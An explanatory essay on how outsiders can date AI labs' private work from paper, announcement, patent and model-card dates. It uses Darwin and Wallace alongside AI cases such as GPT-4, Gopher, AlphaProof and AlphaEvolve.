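# Inferring private AI lab progress from the timing of public papers

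## What can the date of a paper tell an outsider about earlier private work?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, among them OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, do much of their research in private. Outsiders learn of a result when the company publishes or announces it. They rarely learn when the staff began or finished the work, or what other results the company hasn't released, so they try to infer these things from the release dates. Historians of science face the same task, and one of their cases is unusually well documented.

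The theory of evolution by natural selection was first presented publicly on 1 July 1858, when the Linnean Society of London heard one account by Charles Darwin and another by Alfred Russel Wallace. An outsider judging by that date alone would have thought the two men were equally far along. In *Acceptance Speech on Receiving the Darwin-Wallace Medal*, Wallace (1909) said that the idea had come to Darwin in October 1838 and to himself in February 1858. He remembered thinking it out, writing it up and posting it within a week. He added that he would have had no complaint if the credit had been divided in the same proportion, "as 20 years is to one week".

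*Working time* is the time from the start of a project to its finished result, and *disclosure lag* is the time from the finished result to its first public appearance. Their sum is the *hidden period*, the time the work existed before the public knew of it. Wallace's hidden period was four to five months, nearly all of it disclosure lag. Darwin's was close to twenty years, though both ended on the same day.

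### When did Darwin finish?

How much of Darwin's twenty years was working time and how much was disclosure lag depends on when he finished, which historians dispute. He wrote a 35-page pencil sketch of the theory in 1842 and a 230-page essay in 1844, and he left his wife instructions to have the essay enlarged and published if he died. If the essay counts as the finished result, he worked for about six years and then held it back for fourteen. Several biographers have told the story this way and attributed the wait to fear of his colleagues' reaction, of religious persecution, or of losing his respectability.

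*Mind the gap* (van Wyhe, 2007) finds no clear evidence that Darwin avoided publishing his theory. Darwin published ten books between 1839 and 1846, mostly from his voyage on the *Beagle*, then spent eight years on barnacles. In his letters from those years, he consistently planned to turn to the species book after finishing his current work. Van Wyhe calculates from a letter of November 1845 that Darwin expected to publish on species around 1853, and attributes the further delay to the barnacles and to illness. On this reading, Darwin was working for almost all of the twenty years and was still working when Wallace's essay arrived.

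Whether Darwin kept the theory secret is a separate dispute. Van Wyhe names more than two dozen people who knew Darwin believed that species change, but grants that Darwin usually kept the mechanism, natural selection, to himself. Buchanan and Bradley (2017), in *Darwin's Delay*, reply that before the barnacle years he was "only selectively and strategically open" even about this belief. On either account, someone who had heard the talk around Darwin would have known his subject but probably not his result.

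Murdock, Allen and DeDeo (2018), in *The Development of Darwin's Origin of Species*, used statistics to study when Darwin finished his theory. They trained a topic model on the books he recorded reading and used it to measure how far each of his drafts departed from that reading. *On the Origin of Species* (1859) was closer to what he had read by 1859 than the earlier essays were to what he had read when he wrote them, and they take this as support for the view that he needed the extra years. But they also found that Wallace's essay was closer to Darwin's drafts of 1842 and 1844 than to the *Origin*. That fits Darwin's own judgment a week after reading the essay, when he wrote in *To Charles Lyell* (25 June 1858) that it contained nothing his own copy of 1844 did not set out more fully.

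The answer probably depends on which result one is dating. By 1844 Darwin had written down natural selection, the mechanism that Wallace duplicated, but he did not have the fully argued case until much later. The same ambiguity arises whenever an AI lab has a method that works in a small test and then spends months building and checking a full system around it.

### Why the two papers appeared on one day

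The two men's work shared a date because Wallace's essay prompted the release of Darwin's, not because their projects happened to end together. Wallace had sent the essay to Darwin and asked him to pass it on to Lyell. Darwin, in *To Charles Lyell* (18 June 1858), reported its arrival and lamented that, as Lyell had warned, somebody had forestalled him. In modern terms, he thought Wallace had *scooped* him, or beaten him to publication with the same result. Lyell and the botanist Joseph Hooker then put together extracts from Darwin's old manuscripts, and both men's work was made public thirteen days after that letter. Darwin's half was a *response release*, a publication brought forward because a rival has published or is about to.

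Even the day was set by chance. The Linnean Society had planned its last meeting before the summer for 17 June, but cut it short out of respect for Robert Brown, a former president who had died a week earlier. The council added a meeting on 1 July because it needed to fill his seat.

A *trigger* is an event that prompts or enables several teams to start, such as a paper, a talk, a new model or a rumour. Darwin and Wallace shared a trigger, Thomas Malthus's *Essay on the Principle of Population*. Darwin read it in September 1838 and almost immediately saw how it applied to species. Wallace read it before he went abroad, but his theory came to him years later, when he suddenly recalled the essay. Teams with the same trigger may therefore start at different times. This also wasn't much of a *priority race*, in which two or more teams work on the same result at the same time and each hopes to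 publish first, because neither man knew that the other was close to the same theory.

Two results are *independent* if each was reached without knowledge of the other's result, method or progress. In *From J. D. Hooker and Charles Lyell to the Linnean Society*, Hooker and Lyell vouched that Darwin and Wallace had conceived the theory "independently and unknown to one another". They were very likely right about the theory, but Wallace knew something of Darwin's progress. By January 1858 he had told a friend that Darwin was preparing a large work on species and might arrive at a different conclusion, so he seemingly didn't know Darwin's answer.

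Some writers have also accused Darwin of using Wallace's essay to revise his own theory before admitting that he had received it. A letter that Wallace sent from the Moluccas, in what is now Indonesia, by the mail steamer of March 1858 bears a Leicester postmark of 3 June. If the essay travelled on the same ship, Darwin had it for a fortnight before he said so. Van Wyhe and Rookmaaker (2012), in *A new theory to explain the receipt of Wallace's Ternate Essay*, give two reasons to think that Wallace posted it in April instead. His covering letter was a reply to one from Darwin, which could not have reached the island of Ternate before the steamer of 9 March. And in his surviving correspondence from Ternate, Wallace never answered a letter by the boat that brought it. They then used newspapers and post-office records to trace the April mail through ten stages over 75 days to Darwin's house,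 where it arrived on 18 June.

The chain of ships proves only that a letter posted in April would have arrived on the day Darwin claimed. The reply is better evidence for the posting date, because nobody can answer a letter before receiving it. Similarly, if a modern paper uses a dataset released in March, the authors were still working in March.

Participants' memories are less reliable. Wallace recalled posting the essay within a week of having the idea, which does not fit an April steamer. Hooker and Lyell dated Darwin's first sketch to 1839, but he wrote it in 1842. They also dated his letter to the American botanist Asa Gray to October 1857, but he wrote it on 5 September. The modern editors of Darwin's letters trace both mistakes to Darwin's own notes. Davies (2013), in *1 July 1858*, stressed that Hooker and Lyell made the case for Darwin's earlier work with only an extract from the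 1844 essay and a copy of the letter to Gray.

### From start to publication

A modern paper has more dates than Wallace's essay did, and they mark different stages. Suppose a team starts a project on 1 January and has its result on 1 May. The team submits a manuscript to a conference on 15 May, posts it online as a preprint on 1 June, and sees it published in the proceedings in December. The working time is four months, the disclosure lag is one month, and the hidden period is five months. Most people will find the December date in a citation, but it doesn't affect these figures because the result was already public in June.

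A *preprint* is a manuscript that its authors make public without waiting for a journal or conference to accept it. *Peer review* is the reading of a manuscript by other specialists, who advise the editors on whether to accept it. A *conference deadline* is the last day to submit papers for a given meeting, so unrelated teams submit in the same week. An *internal model* is an AI system that a company has trained and that its own staff can use, but that it has not released. When a paper is based on work with an internal model, that work may have been finished well before any date an outsider could check.

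A journal received van Wyhe and Rookmaaker's postal study of Wallace's letter on 31 August 2011, got a revised version on 14 September, accepted it on 19 September and printed it in 2012. A reader can tell from these dates that acceptance took nineteen days, but not how long van Wyhe and Rookmaaker had spent studying Dutch shipping news before submitting it.

The order of these points varies. Some teams post a preprint before they submit it anywhere, and a company may announce a result without a paper. The disclosure lag ends when the result first appears in public.

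### Start, finish and lead

Someone who asks how long a lab has "had" a result may want to know when the work began, when the team finished it, or how far ahead the lab is today. People often mix up these questions, but different dates are relevant to each.

From a publication date alone, an outsider can infer only the latest time the work could have started. This is the publication date minus the *minimum production time*, the shortest time in which a team could have done the work its paper reports. For Wallace's essay, that minimum was perhaps a week. The date does not rule out a much earlier start, such as Darwin's, twenty years before publication. To work out the earliest possible start, an outsider needs a trigger without which the work was impossible, or dated internal documents.

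A paper's submission or preprint date gives the latest likely date for the finish, since a written-up result existed by then. The newest thing the paper uses or responds to suggests the earliest. These dates are sometimes close together, which makes the finish the easiest of the three to pin down.

The *private lead* is how far a lab's internal work is ahead of what is public on a given date. A paper's date can't show how large that lead is, because the paper covers work that the lab has decided to stop hiding. On 30 June 1858, Darwin's private lead consisted of his whole theory and more than ten draft chapters of a book about it. Two days later the theory was public and only the chapters were still private. His lead had shrunk, but an outsider who had just learned that the theory had been hidden for twenty years might have guessed that Darwin was now twenty years ahead of everyone.

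The length of a lead is also a poor guide to how long a rival needs to catch up. Wallace reached the core of the theory within days of having the idea, but his working time was years if it includes his earlier specimen collecting and his 1855 paper on the origin of new species.

### The inference from two papers at once

Companies choose what to publish and when, so outsiders can't simply read private progress from publication dates. Fortune (2024) quoted an Anthropic executive who called details of the company's training decisions "heavily proprietary". In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both had AI systems that reached gold-medal scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. OpenAI announced its score on a Saturday morning, shortly after the organisers had named the student winners. Google announced later, and its project leader, Thang Luong,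 said it had waited out of respect for the students, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI and Google outdo the mathletes but not each other*. This is the company's own account of its motives, given during a quarrel with a rival. If it is accurate, Google's delay was a courtesy, and an outsider could not infer from the order of the announcements which company had reached its score first.

*Near-simultaneous publication* means that two teams publish the same or nearly the same result within hours to a few weeks of each other. It does not necessarily mean that both teams had been working on the result for months, even though hard results take time. In 1858, an estimate of months would have been far too short for Darwin and, by Wallace's own account, far too long for Wallace. A single case proves little, but coincidences of this kind are not rare in science.

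A case from 2026 gives more reason to doubt the "months". The Decoder reported that two teams, both using the AI model GPT-5.6, had solved the same problem in quantum cryptography three hours apart. The problem concerned unclonable encryption, which uses quantum physics to prevent anyone from making a usable copy of an encrypted message. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, worked on one team, and the professors Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai on the other. The teams took different approaches and were considering merging their papers. According to Scientific American, Ragavan had tried the problem a couple of years earlier and failed, then saw it raised again in a talk and was surprised that it was still open. He set the model to work in two-hour stretches, checking and redirecting it after each one, and after several rounds he had a proof that he believed. His project took a couple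 of years if dated from the failed attempt, but several two-hour sessions if dated from when he turned to the model.

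## How long do review, conferences and company approval delay a paper?

A proof that takes a few two-hour sessions to find can take months to reach print. The team has to write it up, and company staff usually need permission to release it. They then submit the manuscript to a journal or conference, wait for reviews, revise it, and wait again for publication. This whole delay is disclosure lag, unless the team makes the result public earlier.

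### Writing and company approval

Outsiders know least about the first two stages, because teams rarely publish the date of a first draft or of a manager's approval. Writing doesn't have to take long, since papers can be short. For example, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) limits the main text of a submission to nine pages.

Approval can take much longer. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The company wanted to keep a competitive edge, according to Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). It imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI papers, and researchers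 often had to persuade several members of staff that a paper was worth publishing, according to a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* describes the delay more loosely, saying management sometimes held papers back for up to six months. It also says the company barred publication of some papers that contained sensitive information about Google's Gemini models or a comparison that made Gemini look bad.

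All four outlets were summarising the same newspaper article, so their agreement adds no evidence. They differ on whether the embargo is a fixed six months or a maximum of six months, which affects date estimates. If it is fixed, an outsider can assume that the team behind an embargoed paper finished at least six months before it came out. If it is a maximum, the outsider can't assume any particular delay without knowing how long the company held that paper. In both versions, the rule covers only some work on generative AI, so it is no reason to assume a six-month delay for a DeepMind paper on biology.

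The company confirmed to the Financial Times that its rules were changing but did not say how. It said it had always been committed to advancing AI research and that the new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

One current researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now". The transformer is the design behind most of today's language models, and Google researchers published it in 2017. If this researcher is right, the most valuable results are now the least likely to appear. Any average delay that an outsider calculates from published papers will then be too short, since a paper that never comes out has no date to include. (Companies also hold back finished models, which is a separate decision with its own delays.)

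### Review at journals and conferences

Journal review times vary widely. The nineteen-day review of the postal study of Wallace's letter was unusually quick. Björk and Solomon (2013) found in *The publishing delay in scholarly peer-reviewed journals* that the average time from submission to publication ranged from about nine months in chemistry to about eighteen in business and economics.

Machine learning researchers mostly submit papers to conferences, which have fixed timetables. The three main ones are ICLR, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). The table gives the planned dates for one recent round of each. ICML's review and decision dates come from a listing in AI Scholar's *ICML 2026*, and the other dates come from the organisers.

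| Conference | Papers due | Reviews reach authors | Decisions | Conference | Deadline to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026 | 28 January 2026 | 24 March | 30 April | from 6 July | 92 days |
| NeurIPS 2026 | 6 May 2026 | 22 July | 24 September | from 8 December | 141 days |
| ICLR 2027 | 25 September 2026 | 5 November | 16 December | 2027 | 82 days |

Researchers whose papers are accepted wait roughly three to five months for a decision. At ICML and NeurIPS, they wait five to seven months from the deadline to the conference. Timetables change from year to year. ICLR's *Call for Papers* for the previous round listed a deadline of 24 September 2025 and decisions in late January, about four months later, whereas the current round allows less than three months.

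These figures assume the conference accepts the paper at the first attempt. Suppose a team submitted a paper to NeurIPS in May 2026 and learned on 24 September that it had been rejected. The ICLR deadline was the next day, but abstracts were due by 18 September, while NeurIPS was still considering the paper. A team that missed ICLR would next try ICML, where the deadline is 22 January 2027 and the main sessions start on 2 August. If ICML accepts the paper, the team will present it 453 days after first submitting it.

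An outsider who sees only "ICML 2027" on that paper could correctly infer that the team had a manuscript by January 2027, but the manuscript existed more than eight months before then. The team could not have saved time by submitting to several conferences at once if one of them was ICLR, which forbids parallel submissions.

ICLR's organisers wrote in their current call that researchers can now "perhaps" take half as long to complete the sort of project they would have submitted five years ago. If that is true, review may take up a growing share of the hidden period for papers without a preprint, even though ICLR has cut its planned review time by about a third.

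### What a preprint changes

A team can make its paper public before learning whether it was accepted. ICLR, for example, lets authors post their manuscript before or during review on arXiv, the preprint server that most machine-learning researchers use. The imaginary team whose paper reached the proceedings in December had a disclosure lag of one month because it posted a preprint in June. Without the preprint, the lag would have been seven months.

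Posting a preprint doesn't avoid the wait for company approval, though, because a researcher whose employer has embargoed a paper can't put it on arXiv either. A university group may post a manuscript within days of finishing it, while a company preprint posted the same afternoon may describe work finished six months earlier. An outsider who compared only the arXiv dates would think the two projects were finished at about the same time.

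ICLR also conducts part of its review in public. The reviews go online while the authors are still anonymous, and anyone logged in to the review site can comment. The organisers reveal the authors' names after the decisions, so a result can be public for several weeks before outsiders know which lab produced it. During that time the disclosure lag has ended, but outsiders cannot yet use the paper to judge a particular lab's progress.

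Authors can't keep an ICLR submission private once the deadline has passed. The site keeps withdrawn and rejected papers online, and it shows the authors' names as soon as a paper is withdrawn. A company therefore can't submit an embargoed result to ICLR until the embargo ends, which adds the months of review to the months of embargo. When a paper appears at a later conference, an outsider can check whether an earlier version was rejected by or withdrawn from ICLR and, if so, move the latest possible finish date back to that ICLR deadline.

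### What the printed dates bound

Many journals print when they received a manuscript, received the revised version, accepted it and published it. The *received* date, like any submission date, shows only that the team had finished the work by then. The team may have already spent months trying another journal.

The *revised* date matters when a rival publishes during the review. Reviewers often ask for further experiments, which the authors add between the first version and the revised one. If the rival's paper came out in that gap, the received date doesn't prove that everything in the printed version came first. The content is more or less fixed by the *accepted* date, so anything made public later is unlikely to have influenced it.

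For a conference paper, the submission deadline serves as the received date and has the same weakness, since authors can change the paper afterwards. ICLR lets authors revise their papers during the public discussion and raises the page limit from nine to ten to make room for new results. NeurIPS authors can submit final versions until 6 November 2026, six months after the submission deadline.

arXiv dates each version of a preprint separately. Anything in version 1 was finished by version 1's date, but authors can add a theorem or an experiment in version 3 and keep the same title. A reader therefore has to open version 1 to check that it contains the contested result. If the result first appears in version 3, the relevant date is version 3's.

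### AlphaGo

DeepMind's AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional Go player on a full-sized board without a handicap. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in a private match at DeepMind's London office. Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, announced the win on 27 January 2016. Google Research's *AlphaGo* page, a copy of the same post, dates the match to 5–9 October 2015.

*Nature* received the paper on 11 November 2015, 33 days after the match. It accepted the paper 55 days later, on 5 January 2016, and published it 22 days after that, on the day of the announcement.

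Dating the work to January 2016 would put it 110 days too late. The true error is probably larger, because the match against Fan Hui tested a program that DeepMind already had. Silver and Hassabis explained that they invited him because AlphaGo seemed ready for a greater challenge than other Go programs. If the result that matters is a program stronger than all the others, rather than a win over a professional, the team had it before October 2015.

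The delay mattered to people trying to judge AlphaGo's strength. DeepMind had arranged for it to play Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. Lee judged from the October games that the program had reached the top amateur level but not yet the professional level, and he lost the match by four games to one.

Lee may partly have misjudged the games, since other professionals who studied them thought AlphaGo was close to professional strength. But the program had also improved since October, so the January paper's fair account of it was out of date by the time Lee played it in March. DeepMind later rated the version that played Fan Hui at 3,144 on the Elo scale, a system for rating players by their results, and the version that played Lee at 3,739. The Elo formula gives the stronger side an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) for a gap of *d* points, so the 595-point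 gap implies that the March version would have won about 97% of games against the October version.

### AlphaProof

The journal date for AlphaProof is misleading, even though Google DeepMind announced the result promptly. AlphaProof proves mathematical statements in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. On 25 July 2024, the company announced in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* that AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry had scored 28 out of 42 points on that year's Olympiad, one point short of a gold medal.

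The students took the contest on 16 and 17 July 2024, and the systems needed up to three days for some of the problems, so the disclosure lag for the score was about a week at most. *Nature* published the paper on AlphaProof on 12 November 2025, 475 days after the announcement. An observer who knew only the journal date would have dated the work almost sixteen months too late.

That observer would also have got the order of events wrong. Google DeepMind's gold-medal score of July 2025 came from a different system, a version of Gemini that wrote its proofs in ordinary language instead of Lean. When the paper on the silver-medal system came out, its successor had been public for nearly four months. The 2024 announcement had briefly mentioned an experimental natural-language system whose results "showed great promise". Readers would have learned more about the company's direction from that mention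 than from the date of the *Nature* paper.

DeepMind outlined AlphaProof's method in its July 2024 announcement but did not publish the full method until November 2025. According to the outline, the team joined a language model to AlphaZero, a learning algorithm that DeepMind had earlier used for chess and Go. Another model translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. AlphaProof then trained for weeks before the contest by trying to prove or disprove millions of statements, and during the contest it trained on variations of the contest problems. A rival could have started work from this outline about 16 months before the full method was available.

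No preprint appeared during that wait. Wieser (2025), who had worked on AlphaProof, wrote in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* on the day of publication that there were no plans to put one on arXiv. He later added that the Olympiad proofs in the paper were effectively those the team had released the year before, without the human comments. This is good evidence that at least the contest results in the paper date from 2024.

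According to the paper, the team used the public version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to generate candidate answers for problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof. Google introduced that model in February 2024 and the team's results were announced in July, so this part of the work must have been done between those months. That is a far narrower range than the journal date could give.

The company's six-month embargo would explain less than half of the long gap, even if it applied to this paper. The team also had to write the paper and get it through review, and had less reason to hurry once the score was public.

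### Patent applications

Patent applications can also help date a lab's past work, but they are a poor guide to its present lead because they are published late. In the United States and under the European Patent Convention, the patent office normally publishes an application about eighteen months after the applicant's earliest filing for the invention. In early October 2026, the applications outsiders can read are mostly ones that companies first filed before about April 2025.

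The date of the earliest filing is called the *priority date*. Examiners judge whether the invention was new by comparing it with what was public before then. In the United States an applicant can file a simpler provisional application first, then a full one within twelve months. The eighteen months still run from the first filing if the applicant claims its date.

By the priority date, a patent applicant must have described the invention in enough detail for a specialist to carry it out. The idea therefore existed by that date, which is often earlier than the preprint's. Under European rules, an inventor's own earlier publication generally counts against the application, so a company that wants a European patent has to file before it posts the paper.

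A patent applicant doesn't need to have built anything, so a priority date in March is good evidence that the lab had a written design in March, but not that it had trained a model with it or that the model worked. Applicants can add material in later filings, and the added parts get a later date, so an outsider has to check which filing first contained the method.

Some inventions appear in patent records late or never. An applicant who files only in the United States can ask the patent office not to publish the application unless it grants the patent. A company may also keep a method as a trade secret instead of filing. An outsider who finds no patents has therefore learned very little about what the lab has.

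## How long have AI labs kept finished work private, and how is that known?

Companies sometimes reveal how long they kept work private when they publish it. They may mention when they finished training a model or how long their engineers have been using an algorithm. The table below gives five cases in which the company or a well-informed outsider has supplied this information.

Three of the dates come from *model cards* or *system cards*, documents in which a developer describes a model and its tests. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) includes one for Gopher, a language model that DeepMind chose not to release. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) accompanied the release of GPT-4, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview, which the company gave only to selected partners. The fourth date comes from *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind's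 announcement of a system that searches for better algorithms.

The fifth case concerns OpenAI's *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Here the date comes from outside OpenAI, from Buck and Anders's *How useful is the information you get* (2026), a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

| Work | In private by | Public | Gap | Source of the private date |
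|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | December 2020 | December 2021 (paper) | about 12 months | Rae and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | 14 March 2023 (release) | about 7 months | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's reasoning work | November 2023 or earlier | September 2024 (release of o1) | 10 months or more | Buck and Anders |
| AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule | May 2024 or earlier | 14 May 2025 (announcement) | more than 12 months | Google DeepMind |
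| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 (test results) | 42 days | Anthropic |

An average of these gaps would mean little because they start and end at different kinds of events. GPT-4's gap runs from the end of a training stage to the sale of a product, while Mythos Preview's runs from the first internal use to a report on a model that most people still couldn't use. The table also leaves out any work that is still secret.

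### GPT-4

OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 "finished training in August of 2022". It released the model in March 2023, between 195 and 225 days later, depending on which day in August training ended. On its product page, OpenAI said it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer. In a passage quoted in *GPT 4*, a reference page on the website LifeArchitect, OpenAI said the safety work took eight months, probably counting both August and March.

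How long a finished model was kept private depends on which stage of training is counted as the finish. Language models first learn to predict the next word across a huge body of text (*pretraining*), and then developers use smaller sets of examples and human ratings to make them follow instructions (*fine-tuning*). Buck and Anders take August 2022 to be the end of pretraining. That fits the system card, in which OpenAI describes an early fine-tuned version and a later launch version. OpenAI tested the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before the release.

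By late summer 2022, OpenAI had a model with most of GPT-4's ability, but the product it sold in March 2023 may have been only days old. OpenAI probably couldn't have sold the August model. It reported that even its expert testers had trouble working with the version without fine-tuning. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an early form of GPT-4, opened to the public in February 2023, about a month before OpenAI announced GPT-4. The chatbot scolded some of its users, so the fine-tuning may still have needed work then.

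Some people outside OpenAI also knew about the model. The company began recruiting outside testers in August 2022 and eventually worked with more than 50 experts.

### Gopher

DeepMind's researchers gave Gopher a "model date" of December 2020 and published their paper a year later. They didn't define the term, but a December date is consistent with the dates of the training text. They collected the web pages and computer code in November 2020 and used a copy of Wikipedia from October. If training ended in December, DeepMind trained the model within two months of collecting about half of its training text.

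The paper includes some work that is much newer than Gopher itself, such as a comparison with Jurassic-1, a model that another company published in 2021. An outsider who dated Gopher by the newest model in the comparison would have placed it months too late.

Gopher also gives a rough measure of a past private lead. Rae and colleagues found published results from other language models for 124 of their 152 tasks, and Gopher beat the best published result on about 81% of those 124. Gopher dated from December 2020, so a year later it was still ahead of the best public results on most of these tasks. This suggests that DeepMind's private lead on them had been at least a year. However, DeepMind chose the tasks and ran the tests itself, and the comparison doesn't rule out that a rival had an equally good private model.

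### OpenAI's reasoning work

According to Buck and Anders, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, was much better than earlier models in some areas, and the company kept it secret for ten months. They count from November 2023, when press reports named an internal OpenAI project called Q\*, to o1's release in September 2024.

This is the weakest of the five dates. It depends on Q\* and o1 belonging to the same line of work, which many observers believe, and it doesn't establish what OpenAI had in November 2023. The company may have had only a method that worked in small tests. Ten months is therefore the minimum time OpenAI had been working on the approach, and probably longer than it had o1 itself.

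"Secret" is also too strong a word, because newspapers reported the rumour at the start of the ten months, and that could have prompted a rival to begin similar work. Buck and Anders have heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed the other companies already knew about the technique, which would mean that OpenAI was underestimating its lead.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose computer programs, tests the programs automatically and builds on the best ones. It produced a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The company said the rule recovers 0.7% of its computing resources on average. When Google DeepMind announced the system on 14 May 2025, the rule had been "in production for over a year".

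AlphaEvolve, or an earlier version of it, must have found the rule by May 2024. The discovery was probably earlier, since engineers would have tested the rule before using it in Google's data centres. The gap between discovery and publication is at least twice as long as the six-month embargo that Google DeepMind reportedly puts on some papers.

The date applies only to the scheduling rule. The company also announced a faster way to multiply 4×4 matrices and a 1% cut in the training time of its Gemini models, but didn't say when it found either one. AlphaEvolve's performance depends on the language models it uses, so the May 2025 system may have been much stronger than the one that found the rule.

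The general direction of the work was already public, since Google had shown in 2023 that language models could discover new mathematical results by writing short functions. Google released a white paper the day it announced AlphaEvolve, but Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science* reported that researchers outside the company could not yet use the system. Google had been able to benefit from the scheduling rule all year without selling anything, so it did not have to reveal the work to launch a product.

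### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. It published the model's test results on 7 April. Buck and Anders put this gap at one month, but the dates in the system card are six weeks apart.

Anthropic had some form of the model for at least six weeks, because it had seen signs of the model's abilities during training. Most of the published tests used the final version, which staff may have had for less time.

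Anthropic published the results for Mythos Preview but decided against a general release, largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic offered the model for defensive use to organisations that maintain important software. In June 2026 the company released a newer model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for restricted use (Anthropic, 2026).

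Outsiders also knew about OpenAI's o3 before they could use it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, dates o3's publication to 20 December 2024 and its release to 16 April 2025, so outsiders had its test scores for 117 days before they could try it.

### Did rivals know the Chinchilla result first?

In March 2022 DeepMind published the Chinchilla result, named after the model it trained as a test. The result was that developers get the best performance from the computing they use if they increase a language model's size and its training text in roughly equal proportion. Most large models of the time were therefore too big for the amount of text they were trained on. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with a quarter of the size, more than four times the training text and about the same computing.

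Buck and Anders write that people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the result before DeepMind published it. They make this claim in a single sentence, without naming anyone, giving a date or citing a document. It is plausible, because they talk regularly to staff at these companies and any lab with enough computing power could have run similar experiments, but it is still hearsay. "Knew" could mean that a few employees had noticed the pattern in their own tests, or that the companies were already planning their models around it.

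GPT-4 can't be used to establish whether OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling rule before DeepMind published it in March 2022. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, training compute and dataset construction, citing competition and safety. Even those details wouldn't be enough, because GPT-4 finished pretraining five months after the Chinchilla paper came out, and OpenAI could have learned the rule from it. Better evidence would be a dated internal memo, or a model trained before March 2022 on far more text than was usual for its size.

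DeepMind probably reached the Chinchilla result during the fifteen months before it published, judging by how it trained its earlier Gopher models. It trained all six on 300 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words), although the largest was thousands of times bigger than the smallest. If the team had known the Chinchilla result in late 2020, it would presumably have trained a smaller model on more text.

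### What the traces can date

A training date in a model card is useful only if the reader knows which stage of training it refers to, as the GPT-4 example shows. Developers can also leave the date out, and outsiders then have to look for other evidence of when the model was trained.

One clue to a model's age is its *knowledge cutoff*, the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. The developers can't have finished collecting text before the latest event it describes, so the cutoff gives an earliest date for the end of data collection. *GPT 4* puts GPT-4's cutoff at September 2021. From this alone, an outsider could have worked out that the finished model was at most about 18 months old when OpenAI released it, though it was actually around seven months old. The same method gives a much closer estimate for Gopher, which could have been at most 13 months old when its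 paper appeared and was about 12.

A cutoff can't show when the research began, because a team may work on a model's design for years before it gathers the text. It can mislead about the finish as well:

- A developer may add recent documents during fine-tuning, so a model may know about events that happened after its pretraining ended.
- A developer may train a model in June on text gathered in February. The model's ignorance of March does not mean that it existed in March.
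- People keep writing about an event for months after it happens. The last few months before the cutoff are therefore thinly covered, and the cutoff can seem earlier than it was.

Asking the model for its cutoff is unreliable too, since much of what it learned about AI models comes from text about older ones.

Code histories can be more exact. Systems such as Git record a date and an author for each change, so if a lab publishes its code with the full history, an outsider can see when a method first appears. A genuine date shows that the code existed by then, though not that it worked. But Git takes its dates from the programmer's computer, and the lab can rewrite the history before publishing it. The lab can also publish all its code as a single change on the day of release, which leaves no earlier history to read. Changes that staff sent to somebody else's public project are better evidence,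 because the site hosting the project keeps its own record of when they arrived.

Staff sometimes say when they did the work, but often too vaguely to be much use. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic had released two versions under that name, about seven and three months before he wrote, so the delay between training and release could have been anywhere from two to nine months. Amodei was comparing the model with one from DeepSeek, a Chinese rival, and an earlier training date made Anthropic look further ahead.

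A lawsuit can force a company to hand over emails and internal reports written at the time, which don't depend on anyone's memory. An email of 3 May that describes a result is strong evidence that somebody at the company had the result by then, but it doesn't show how much earlier they had it. The parties quote the documents that help their case, and courts often let companies black out trade secrets. A lawsuit may also come years after the work, if it comes at all. None of the five dates in the table comes from a court record.

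### How far ahead are the labs now?

People who estimate the private lead may mean what a lab's staff know, how much better its internal model performs, or how long the company waits before releasing it. These three things can differ widely. A company could spend six months holding back a model that is barely better than its public one, or release a far better model within weeks and never reveal its training methods.

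For the Redwood Research estimate, Buck, who drafted the post, asked how far into the future a crystal ball would have to see before he valued it as much as a job inside a company like OpenAI or Anthropic. He compared them only on information that would help him make AI go well. His median guess was 2.5 months.

He thinks the most important thing insiders know is how companies train their models to behave safely and what goes wrong. He ranks advance knowledge of what new models can do second, and thinks this advantage has shrunk because competition pushes companies to release models soon after finishing and testing them. He ranks secret algorithms last. In his view, few of them have mattered much for safety, and developers of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind.

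The figure of 2.5 months understates the labs' lead over most outsiders, because Buck has friends at the companies and hears a lot of gossip. An employee doesn't know everything that the company knows, either. Buck guesses that being a technical employee closes more than half of the gap in knowledge between an outside researcher and the chief executive. Employees also have to wait for news of other companies, as outsiders do.

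The estimate also depends on what Buck cares about. If a lab had kept the proof of a famous theorem private for a year, that would barely change his figure, since he would learn little about safety from the proof. The evidence is also thin. Buck says his figure is close to the median view of the company staff he has asked, but he would like to see a proper survey.

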